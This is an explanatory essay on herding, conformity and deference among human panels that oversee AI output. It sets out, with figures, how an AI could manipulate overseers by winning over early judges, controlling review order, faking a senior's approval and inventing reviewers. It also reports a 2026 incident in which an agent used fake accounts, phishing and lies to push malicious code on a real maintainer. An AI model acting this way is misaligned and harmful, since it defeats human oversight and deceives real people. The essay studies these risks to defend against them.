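Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) calculate in *Lone wolf or herd animal?* that a majority of nine independent judges, each wrong 30% of the time, is wrong 9.9% of the time. A majority of fifteen is wrong 5% of the time, and a majority of twenty-five less than 2%. A line of judges who see one another's verdicts never improves in this way. A line of a hundred is wrong 15.5% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 16.3% for a majority of five independent judges.

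A record of twenty approvals and no rejections looks the same whether the judges decided independently or in turn, each seeing the earlier verdicts. If they decided independently, the odds that the output is sound are about 23 million to one. If they decided in turn, the odds are about 5.4 to one, because only the first two approvals provide any evidence.

A chain of sign-offs that stops at the first rejection loses even more. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the reverse case, a paper that goes to one journal after another until one accepts it. A referee who learns of earlier rejections leans towards rejecting the paper too, so only rejections can cascade, whereas in a chain of sign-offs only approvals can. If nine judges decide independently and any of them can block the output, about one flaw in 50,000 gets past all nine. If they can see the earlier sign-offs and reason as above, a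 flaw gets past all nine whenever it gets past the first two, which happens 9% of the time.

Judges in a cascade still have their own evidence, but their verdicts no longer reveal it. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which each judge can see the earlier judges' signals as well as their verdicts. In that version, a judge who goes along with the majority still adds her signal to the evidence available to later judges, and enough contrary signals eventually reverse the group's verdict.

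Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little evidence. A small amount of new public information, such as a test result that every judge can see, can overturn one. So can a judge with unusually good evidence. In the example, a judge whose signal is right more than 84.5% of the time should trust it over any number of colleagues in a cascade.

### Why the earliest verdicts become targets

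Suppose nine judges review a flawed output and the majority decides. The AI can win over a particular judge, guaranteeing her approval, without her colleagues knowing. The table gives the chance that the flawed output is approved.

| Judge won over | Nine independent judges | Nine judges in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.9% | 16.0% |
| First or second | 19.4% | 41.6% |
| Third or fourth | 19.4% | 26.9% |
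| Fifth or sixth | 19.4% | 20.7% |
| Seventh, eighth or ninth | 19.4% | 18.1% |
| Both first and second | 35.3% | 100% |

When the judges vote independently, winning over any one of them raises the AI's chance of approval by about 9.5 percentage points. When they speak in turn, winning over either of the first two raises it by almost 26 points, and winning over the last raises it by 2, because a cascade has usually started before she votes. If the AI wins over both of the first two, the other seven approve without any further effort from the AI.

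An AI could therefore also benefit from influencing the order in which overseers speak. Committees that vote around the table, as US drug advisory committees once did, have a visible order. In code review, the order may depend on who is at work when the AI submits a change, so an AI that chooses when to submit can affect the order.

These figures assume that the later judges take the early verdicts at face value. If they suspected that the AI had influenced the first two judges, they would do better to wait for a larger lead before disregarding their own signals. The figures also assume that all judges are equally good and know it, whereas on real panels a senior colleague's verdict often counts for more.

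### Cascades in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Anderson and Holt tested the theory with two urns. Participants each saw a private draw from one of the urns, took turns announcing which urn they thought it came from, and earned money if they were right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible.

Hung and Plott replicated this result in *Information Cascades* (2001). They also ran a version that rewarded people for conforming to what others reported, and again found substantial cascades. Paid raters may face a similar incentive if a developer judges them by how often they agree with other raters.

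But people do not copy as readily as the theory predicts. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments. The average participant went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one, although any odds better than even would have justified doing so. Most participants did not follow others when doing so would have benefited them.

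In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found a smaller bias towards one's own evidence than Weizsäcker had. Weizsäcker had estimated the quality of the signals from the data, even though the experimenters had told participants the true quality, and this could make rational players look biased. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true values and a slightly different set of 13 experiments, covering 30,683 decisions. They found that people followed others 60% of the time when they should have, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and trusted their own signal 92% of the time when they should have.

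This bias makes the person who has it less accurate but helps the colleagues who come later. Suppose every judge in the example followed her own signal against a lead of two and followed the majority only at a lead of three. A judge whose signal contradicts a lead of two would then be right 30% of the time, instead of the 70% she could reach by following the majority. But the chance that the whole line settles on the wrong verdict would fall from 15.5% to 7.3%. An AI that persuaded the first two judges to accept a flawed output would get a long line to accept it 42.5% of the time, instead of every time.

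Cascades could still matter among overseers, even if overseers tend to be stubborn. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) had participants watch the guesses of people whose private signals were right two-thirds of the time. Some of these observers had signals that were right 86% of the time. The visible guesses never contained more than two signals' worth of information, so the well-informed observers should always have trusted their own signals. Yet once the guesses against an observer's signal outnumbered those supporting it by four or more, the average observer followed the majority. The well-informed observers would have earned more if they had seen nobody else's guesses.

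Observers with weak signals made the opposite mistake and often clung to them when a single contrary guess was better evidence. March and Ziegelmeyer traced this mistake mainly to the observers' low opinion of how sensibly others used their evidence. Well-informed observers, by contrast, gave in to long runs of contrary guesses even in a version where they could see the other people's signals directly. This is a problem for a panel with one specialist, because she is the person most able to break a wrong cascade and a long run of approvals makes her doubt herself.

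People also differ widely in how they treat others' choices. Duffy and colleagues let participants choose between a new private signal and their group's earlier guesses. The correct answer could change after the group guessed. The group's guesses were the better source when the answer had a 90% chance of staying the same, and the private signal was better when that chance was only 60%. About 63% of participants picked the better source more than three-quarters of the time. Another 19% chose the private signal that often, and 17% chose the group's guesses that often, even though each was sometimes the worse source. An overseer who behaves like this last group might rely on colleagues' approval of an AI system even after the developer has changed it.

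### Going along without being convinced

People in a cascade follow others because they believe them, but participants in Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments had little reason to believe the others in the room. Each participant sat with six to eight confederates, people working for Asch, and said aloud which of three lines matched a reference line. On certain trials, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that the 123 participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those trials.

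Some participants said afterwards that they had knowingly given a wrong answer. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recall in *Social Influence among Experts* that participants said they had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results or anger the others. This is normative influence in Deutsch and Gerard's sense, although some participants may also have doubted what they saw.

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch reported that participants erred only a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer as when they faced a unanimous group. Even a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer reduced their errors. If an AI benefits from social pressure on a panel, silencing the last open objector therefore helps it by more than her one vote, because anyone who privately agrees with her also becomes more likely to give in.

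Later researchers found the same effect at a somewhat lower level. Franzen and Mader cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Rod Bond and Peter Smith, in which 44 close replications had an average error rate of 25%. Most of the participants were male students at American universities.

Franzen and Mader ran their own replication in Switzerland in 2021, with 202 valid participants and five confederates in each group. Without payment for accuracy, participants gave the wrong answer on 33% of the trials where the confederates did. When each correct answer earned one Swiss franc, the rate fell to 25%. It also rose with difficulty, from 10% on an easy unpaid trial to 47% on a harder one. When the confederates answered correctly, almost nobody made a mistake.

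The same participants then answered yes or no to five political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power. The share saying yes was on average 38 percentage points higher when the confederates had all said yes than when they had all said no. Intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval did not reliably predict who conformed, so an organisation could not easily solve the problem by using a personality test to choose independent-minded overseers.

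Paying people for accuracy does not always reduce conformity. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues, in which 90 people identified figures they had seen, after two confederates had given wrong answers. A prize for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small, and results from other studies of incentives are mixed. The finding would make sense if people who badly want to be right, but cannot tell the answer themselves, look to others for it. Higher stakes may therefore help an overseer who has clearly seen a flaw to resist colleagues' wrong verdicts, but make an unsure overseer rely on colleagues more.

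### When experts compare notes

Experts know more than Asch's students did and have more reason to care about accuracy. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested whether this protects them from conformity. They recruited faculty members at seven US medical schools to score 47 research proposals, then showed 247 of them invented scores attributed to other reviewers. For each reviewer, these scores were either all above or all below their own.

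Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of these reviews, nearly always towards the invented scores and usually by one point out of eight. In a control group that saw no other scores, no one changed theirs. Reviewers were anonymous to one another and so had little to fear from disagreeing, which makes informational influence the likelier explanation. Moving towards peers' scores is reasonable if those scores are real, but the experiment shows that experts will also move towards a made-up consensus.

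Reviewers lowered very high scores 64% of the time but raised very low ones only 24% of the time. If overseers of AI behave similarly, it would be harder to talk them out of a rejection than out of an approval, which would favour caution. However, these reviewers were scoring other people's proposals in a funding competition, and an engineer who wants to ship a product has different reasons to approve or reject.

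The largest experiment on who speaks first took place at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2020. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) covered 1,544 borderline papers and 2,797 reviewers. Each paper usually had three or four reviewers. They first wrote independent reviews with scores from 1 to 6, then read one another's reviews and discussed the paper online without knowing one another's names.

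For 755 of the papers, chosen at random, the organisers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join in. For the other 789, they reversed the order. If they had asked only one reviewer, they would also have changed who took part, and that could have caused any difference in outcomes.

The requests changed who spoke first enough to test for herding. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group and 9% in the second, and the first speaker's initial score averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. If the first speaker swayed the others, the conference should have accepted a larger share of papers from the first group. It accepted 21% of them, compared with 25% in the second group, which is the opposite of the effect expected from herding. The difference was not statistically significant, with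 a 95% confidence interval from 8 percentage points lower in the first group to 1 point higher.

The requests changed the opening speaker in fewer than half of the discussions, so the data could still fit a true effect of two or three points where they succeeded, but not a large one. In the 2020 preprint of the same study, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues also examined 937 papers on which reviewers disagreed more sharply, and found acceptance rates of 21% and 26%, again with no significant difference. They considered whether first speakers might sway others by softening their own position, since those who opened negatively raised their scores a little on average, but found no good evidence for this.

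The reviewers still influenced one another. Their scores moved towards the average of the initial reviews, regardless of who spoke first, and the spread of scores narrowed by about a fifth. More agreement does not necessarily mean more accuracy. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of hospital care. After discussion, the reviewers in each pair agreed more with each other, but not with other pairs.

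Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. In a 1987 experiment, the first solution anyone proposed predicted a group's decision better than the average of the members' earlier private opinions. But the first speakers in that study had volunteered, and volunteers may be more assertive. In a 1992 experiment, Suzanne Weisband found that first speakers chosen at random had much less influence than those who chose themselves, though the other members knew the choice was random. Some of the apparent influence of speaking first may therefore come from the kind of person who chooses to do it.

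### Students, peer reviewers and overseers of AI

None of these experiments involved people overseeing an AI. Asch's set-up is closest to a committee that votes aloud on a flaw its members can plainly see. His participants and the confederates were strangers who would probably never meet again, while committee members have to go on working together. That might make disagreement harder, or easier if they trust one another. Franzen and Mader name this as an open question. The stakes also differ. Approving a dangerous system may cause far more harm than the loss of a Swiss franc, but much of that harm may fall on other people, while the overseer herself bears the awkwardness of objecting.

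The urn experiments isolate the reasoning behind a cascade and make it unusually easy, because participants know how reliable each signal is. A reviewer of AI-written code seldom knows how often she or her colleagues catch subtle faults. She may not know whether they read the code or only the AI's summary of it, so she could copy them too much or too little. The excessive herding that March and Ziegelmeyer found is the more worrying possibility, because a later reviewer will feel least need to check an item that already has many approvals.

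The ICML reviewers are the best match for AI overseers in skill and kind of work, since they read and judged long technical documents for a living or close to it. The result is good reason to doubt that whoever opens a discussion controls its outcome. It is much weaker evidence against cascades. In the cascade model, the damage occurs when a judge sees earlier verdicts before giving her own, but every ICML reviewer had recorded an opinion before seeing anyone else's. The first speaker was therefore repeating a position that the others could already read.

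The researchers who submitted papers also had little chance to exploit the discussion. They could write one response to the reviews, but once the reviewers began talking, they could not take part, see who was wavering, or address one reviewer separately. An AI that answers each overseer's questions during a review can do all of these things, and if other AI agents sit on the panel, it may even be able to help them form a majority. A reviewer who opens a change and finds two approvals already there is in a position much closer to that of the third judge in the line than to that of a reviewer at ICML.

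## Deferring to seniority and expertise

The members of most real panels differ in experience and power, whereas the judges in the cascade model are equally good. A single senior member's verdict may be enough to change the other members' verdicts. Sometimes the overseers treat the AI itself as the best-informed member of the group.

### Three routes through authority

Suppose Ana is a senior engineer, and Ben and Chloe are juniors who review an AI's code with her. The AI could persuade Ana, and Ben and Chloe might then approve the code because she did. A senior person can have this influence without a vote, as the example of Dev showed. Ben and Chloe might instead treat the AI as the expert and accept its account of the code because it has usually been right. Or the AI could tell Ben that Ana has approved the code when she has never seen it.

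An audit of Ana would not uncover a false report of her approval, because in the causal influence diagram that report affects Ben's belief directly, without changing hers. Since Ana is a real colleague, Ben can expose the lie by asking her, though he may see no reason to ask if he trusts the AI more than he trusts Ana. If the AI has persuaded Ana that the code is fine, asking her doesn't help, because she will sincerely confirm it.

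### When deference pays, and for whom

Deferring to a better judge is usually sensible. If Ben is right 70% of the time and Ana 90%, he cuts his error rate from 30% to 10% by adopting her view. But Ana's 90% comes from ordinary cases, where nobody was trying to mislead her. Let m be the chance that the AI has talked her into the wrong verdict on the current item. If Ben adopts her view, he is right with probability 0.9 × (1 − m), which falls below his own 70% once m exceeds 1 − 0.7/0.9, or 22.2%.

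This threshold depends on how often Ben is right and how thoroughly the AI misleads Ana. A junior who is right 80% of the time should stop deferring when m passes 11.1%. If the AI only confuses Ana, so that she is right half the time, Ben can keep deferring until m reaches 50%.

The calculation treats Ben as deciding alone. Suppose instead that Ana sits with four juniors, each right 70% of the time and independent of the others, and the majority decides. If the juniors all adopt her view, the panel is right whenever she is, which is 90% of the time. If all five use their own judgment, the panel is right 89.0% of the time. This is the chance that Ana is right and at least two juniors agree with her (0.9 × 0.916), plus the chance that she is wrong and at least three juniors outvote her (0.1 × 0.652).

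| Chance that the AI has misled Ana | One junior, own judgment | Anyone who adopts Ana's view | Panel of five, all using own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 90% | 89.0% |
| 5% | 70% | 85.5% | 87.8% |
| 10% | 70% | 81% | 86.6% |
| 20% | 70% | 72% | 84.2% |
| 30% | 70% | 63% | 81.8% |
| 50% | 70% | 45% | 77.1% |

Deference therefore raises this panel's accuracy by one percentage point if nobody misleads Ana, but lowers it once m passes about 1.5%. When m is 20%, a junior deciding alone would still do slightly better by deferring, but the panel does much worse if all the juniors defer. The advantage of voting separately shrinks if the juniors have all read the same misleading summary. Treating m as fixed is also unwise, because the AI gains more by misleading Ana when more colleagues follow her.

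An AI that wants approval has a reason to mislead Ana only into approving outputs. Suppose half of all outputs are flawed, Ana and Ben are as accurate on flawed outputs as on sound ones, and the AI misleads her only about flawed ones. If she approves an output that looks flawed to Ben, he should follow her as long as the AI misleads her on fewer than 31.7% of flawed outputs. If she rejects an output that looks sound to him, he should follow her as long as that figure is below 74%. A junior can therefore reasonably defer to a senior's objections even when the AI misleads her too often for him to defer to her approvals.

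### What Milgram's participants were following

The best-known evidence on obedience comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer on a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor, but 65% of participants in the baseline experiment went to the maximum of 450 volts. Psychology students Milgram asked beforehand had expected about 1% to do so.

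Obedience in Milgram's experiment fell to 47% when he moved it from Yale to a rundown office, and to 40% when the participant sat in the same room as the man he was supposedly hurting. People who oversee an AI are usually far away from anyone its mistakes might harm. The psychologist Thomas Blass found obedience rates between 28% and 91% across later replications, with no trend over time.

Milgram thought that obedient people come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants identified with the experimenter's scientific aims and continued because they thought the research was worthwhile. They point to the scripted replies the experimenter used when someone hesitated. One was "The experiment requires that you continue", which appeals to a shared purpose. The last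 was "You have no other choice; you must go on", which is an order. In a partial replication that Jerry Burger published in 2009, no one who heard the last reply continued. This is weaker evidence for their account than it seems, because everyone who heard the order had already resisted the earlier replies.

The economist Robert Shiller offers a simpler explanation. He argues that people have learned that when an expert tells them something is all right, it usually is. The experimenter in Milgram's laboratory was in fact right, because the shocks were fake. The writer Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's records, has challenged the result. She reports that only half of the participants fully believed the shocks were real, and that 66% of those disobeyed. Her critics reply that more than twenty replications and variations, in many countries, have mostly supported Milgram.

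The explanations suggest different remedies for a panel. If overseers approve flawed work because they feel they must obey, a clear right to refuse should help. It would do little for a reviewer who believes in the project and approves because a senior colleague says the release depends on it, since there is no order to refuse. An AI could make the same appeal to a shared mission. A reviewer who simply trusts experts needs to know how the expert reached her view. The baseline experiment can't show which of these reasons is most common among overseers, and because each participant faced the experimenter alone, the 65% is a rate for individuals, not panels.

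### An order by telephone

In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues tested obedience among nurses at work. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, introduced himself as "Dr Smith" and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug. None of them had met him. The drug was a harmless placebo, but its label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, it was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules forbade orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the nurses began to comply before a hidden observer stopped them.

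This is close to the case of an approval that Ana never gave. The only evidence of the caller's authority was his own word, and only one nurse questioned who he was. About half of those who complied had not noticed the dose was too high, and the rest assumed a doctor's dose must be safe. The order seems to have stopped some nurses from checking, so a better understanding of drug doses would not have helped them. The nurses also said doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused, which suggests that normative influence contributed too.

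Of 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital who read a description of the situation, 31 said they would refuse. They were different people, mostly students, with nothing at stake, so the contrast doesn't measure the gap between any one person's intentions and behaviour. Still, an organisation should not rely on its reviewers saying in a survey that they would stand up to a senior manager.

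When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977, only 2 of 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. As Simply Psychology points out, the researchers had changed three things at once: the nurses could consult colleagues, the drug was a familiar one (Valium), and the caller used the name of a doctor they knew. JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos, credits the chance to discuss the decision with others. That may be right, but the familiar drug could explain the result without any discussion, because the nurses already knew what an overdose would do. Using a real doctor's name did not get most of the nurses to follow the false order, at least when they could recognise the danger themselves.

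Both telephone studies concern individual decisions, although nurses in the later study could ask for advice. A 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues tested whole groups. A senior doctor working for the researchers gave 48 emergency teams an incorrect drug order for a child, and 24 of the teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow it when members challenged one another poorly and when the doctor behaved in a more hierarchical way. Those are associations, but it is still discouraging that half the teams followed the order when each included several professionals who could have objected.

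Some people do object, but too gently to change the outcome. In another hospital simulation, *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, low-ranking team members were reluctant to challenge a leader's poor decisions openly. The main reason they gave for staying indirect or silent was that the patient was awake and could hear them. A junior panel member might similarly hold back while a client or the AI itself is reading the discussion. A private way to object would help more than training people to be braver, because training would not remove the audience.

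### Status among expert reviewers

A senior reviewer can have more influence than her colleagues just because she is less willing to change her mind, even if no one defers to her. When Teplitskiy and colleagues showed invented scores to medical faculty, the most cited tenth of the reviewers changed their own scores 24% less often than the others. Women changed theirs about 13% more often than men did, and the gap was larger in fields with few women. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for career stage and the reviewers' self-rated confidence and expertise.

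Greater accuracy doesn't seem to explain why the most cited reviewers are so stubborn. Citation records had almost no correlation with how close a reviewer's initial score came to the average of the other reviewers' scores for the same proposal. That average is an imperfect standard, since a brilliant reviewer may be right to disagree with everyone else. If Ben moves towards Ana's score and she never moves towards his, the panel's average ends up closer to her opinion, whether or not she judges better. If an AI persuades Ana, she is also less likely than Ben to change her mind during discussion.

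Each reviewer in that experiment worked alone and anonymously. The experiment concerned the reviewers' own status, so it doesn't show whether people defer to famous colleagues. In a separate field experiment, economists tested the effect of a famous author's name by inviting more than 3,300 researchers to review the same paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague. When reviewers saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only the junior author's. This finding is also about individuals, and it suggests that attaching a respected person's name to an output could affect verdicts even if nobody claims that the person approved it.

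### When one person defers to an AI

Medical studies offer the clearest measurements of what happens when people rely on an AI for expertise and it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked radiologists to sort breast X-rays into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

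Experience only partly protected the radiologists from the AI's mistakes. Even the most experienced group answered wrongly more than half the time when the AI misled them. The three groups looked almost equally competent when the AI was right, so a manager who watched a panel work with a reliable AI would learn little about which members could catch its mistakes.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) is cautious about such evidence because it comes from single studies or from designs with important limits. In real screening programmes, AI support has helped doctors find more cancers. But other experiments have had broadly similar results to the mammography study. In one, described in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie (*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*), readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers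 they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also spent less time looking at the cancers, so like the nurses who never noticed the dose, they may have erred before weighing any evidence.

A person can also see the right answer and still follow the AI's wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists sometimes received a wrong estimate of a patient's cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had classified the image correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to match the estimate. They combined a wrong classification with the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. A reviewer on a panel may therefore describe a flaw accurately in her comments and still approve the output.

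Wrong advice often does the most harm to the same people whom good advice helps most. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that students lost 9.6% of their accuracy when the AI was wrong, compared with 4.3% for qualified radiographers, although the AI's feedback had a positive effect on both groups overall. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that an AI's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Telling juniors to ignore the AI would therefore deprive them of help they need.

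People judge AI advice for themselves, but they often reject advice that is correct. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than following its incorrect advice hurt them. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time and went against it in 30.5% of trials. Those figures imply that they rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart.

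Giving reasons makes an AI more persuasive. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people moral dilemmas. Some heard six actors on a video call unanimously give answers that most people would reject. Others were alone with a synthetic voice, supposedly an AI, that gave the same kind of answers. When the voice added a sentence or two of philosophical justification, participants conformed nearly as much as those who heard the six people. When it gave only answers, they conformed much less. The justifications were scripted, so a model that could adapt its reasons to the listener might be even more persuasive.

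### When groups take advice from an AI

A group can defer to an algorithm more readily than its members would alone. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 93 individuals and 92 groups of two or three people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, an algorithm that several US states have used, and the groups discussed each case in a chat room until they agreed. When the algorithm was wrong, individuals sided with it 53% of the time and groups 68%.

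The discussion itself seems to have given the algorithm more influence. In the chat logs, people used its prediction as a starting point for their own opinions, and when they disagreed, they sometimes let it break the tie, even though it had no vote. Combining votes doesn't explain the difference, because if three people each independently followed wrong advice 53% of the time, a majority of them would follow it about 54% of the time.

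Groups also followed the algorithm more when it was right, 76% of the time compared with 63% for individuals, and the two were about equally accurate overall. That balance depends on the algorithm's mistakes being unrelated to who believes it. An AI that steered a panel would give bad advice only when aiming for a particular decision. Chiang and colleagues also found that groups whose members thought in different ways relied on the algorithm less but were no more accurate.

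In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave logic puzzles to 22 students working alone and to six teams of four, with advice from a simulated AI that answered 13 of 19 puzzles correctly. The teams were less likely than the individuals to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and they finished with 75% to 79% of the puzzles right, compared with 69% for individuals. Teams that discussed a puzzle before consulting the AI resisted its errors best, but were also more likely to reject its good advice.

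Six teams are too few to outweigh Chiang's 92 groups, but the different tasks may explain why the results conflict. A student who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the AI is wrong, while nobody can prove during a discussion that a defendant will not reoffend. If so, a panel should be better at resisting an AI's wrong answer about whether code leaks passwords than about whether a model is safe enough to release.

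Skilled teams can be hard to mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams competing at question answering gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice from another AI 64.5% of the time. Weak teams relied on AI too much and strong teams too little, so being good at the questions did not make a team good at using AI. An AI may confirm an overseer's mistake more easily than it can create one, and the overseer will feel that a second opinion supports her.

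*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied groups of humans and AIs that had to agree on how to describe something. People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they thought were AIs, but this reluctance weakened when AIs made up a large share of the group. Choosing words is a low-stakes decision, so the result may not carry over to safety reviews.

An AI can help a group decide without giving it an answer to defer to. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three chose between job candidates, with each member holding facts the others lacked. When an AI guided the discussion, the share of groups that agreed on the best candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%. The AI knew neither the candidates' ratings nor the right choice, so it couldn't have steered the groups towards a candidate it preferred. A facilitator with a stake in the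 outcome could steer a group by choosing whose facts to draw out, even if it never recommended anyone.

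## Manufactured consensus around an overseer

An AI that cannot persuade the colleagues an overseer trusts may be able to invent colleagues who agree with it. Manufactured consensus works because people often know little more than how many others agree. Suppose an overseer, Ben, sees that three people have approved a change. He assumes that all three looked at it and could have objected. If one source wrote all three approvals, he has learned only what that source wants.

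Suppose Ben thinks an output is as likely to be flawed as sound, and independent reviewers approve 80% of sound outputs and 20% of flawed ones. Each approval multiplies the odds that the output is sound by four, so three approvals raise them to 64 to one. If the approvals come from a source that would have given them regardless of quality, the odds stay even. Ben seldom knows which kind of approval he has. If 5% of outputs arrive with three fabricated approvals, whatever their quality, and real reviewers judge the rest, three approvals mean odds of only 9.3 to one. Three real reviewers rarely all miss the same flaw, so 87% of the flawed outputs that reach him with three approvals have fabricated ones.

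In a causal influence diagram, a real reviewer's verdict depends partly on evidence she gathered herself, while an invented reviewer's verdict depends only on the AI. Both influence Ben's belief in the same way. Invented reviewers can therefore sway Ben without having a vote, so an aggregation rule that counts only real overseers' votes doesn't protect against them.

Fabricated approvals are most useful to an AI early on. When judges decide in sequence, two invented approvals at the start can set off a cascade just as winning over the first two judges would, and the AI does not have to persuade anybody. Invented approvals can also put pressure on an overseer who is sure of a flaw, because that person may not want to be the only one holding up a change that everyone else seems to support.

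### Invented reviewers in a cybersecurity test

In July 2026, an AI invented supporters for its own work and used them to press a real person to approve it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of this test. In 10 of them, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

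That agent first tried to solve the task within the rules and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a site where developers share code. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), the agent searched GitHub for a project it believed the machine downloaded software from. The developers of the project it chose had nothing to do with the test. The agent submitted a change containing malicious code, which a maintainer, one of the people who decide what enters the project, had to approve.

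iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. The agent also wrote to the developers under invented names. When a GitHub user publicly identified the malicious code, the agent said it had included the code by accident, and it arranged further endorsements. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that, according to AISI's summary of the model's reasoning, the agent timed these endorsements to look like independent feedback. The timing would have helped only if the maintainer was likely to treat each account as a separate judge.

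The maintainer refused. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account that the run ended when the model used up the amount of text it was allowed, while it was still pressing the maintainers to approve. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

A real outsider had pointed to something in the code that anyone could check, so the maintainer had more evidence than a count of endorsements. One real dissenter with evidence may outweigh several invented supporters, but a single refusal cannot show how often such a campaign would succeed. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An overseer who had less time or was reviewing a change with a subtler flaw might have decided differently.

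AISI ran its tests separately, but one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and materials the first had left behind. An organisation that asks several AI agents to review the same item therefore cannot assume they are independent just because it started them separately.

### The conditions of the test

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of their test environment to reach real people. To measure the models' full abilities, it had also switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. The public cannot use the models in this configuration.

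The instructions did not explicitly forbid the agents to use the open internet in this way or to deceive people. AISI explains that forbidding this had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs the instructions also mistakenly told the model that the intended route was off limits, which Constantin reports made the task very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules. That may have pushed the model towards other methods, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since some agents went beyond the rules even when they had the information they needed.

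Nobody was watching the agents closely as they worked. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, as going beyond the intended scope. This figure does not estimate how often the model would invent reviewers in ordinary use, because the conditions were unusual and most of the nine runs did not involve a campaign like the one against the maintainer. The incident does show that a model can think of inventing reviewers without anyone suggesting it.

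### What the replays found

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October 2026. Both were based on replays of the incident, with the models cut off from the real internet. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change, added up to 16 statements suggesting or saying that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue.

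Mythos 5 attacked in every trial, even with all 16 statements included. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 trials. Once about four of the statements had been added, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, yet it attacked just as often as before. Five of the six other models in this comparison showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though for some the gap mostly vanished when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

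An overseer cannot rely on asking an AI whether a plan would harm anyone, because the model may answer correctly and carry out the plan anyway.

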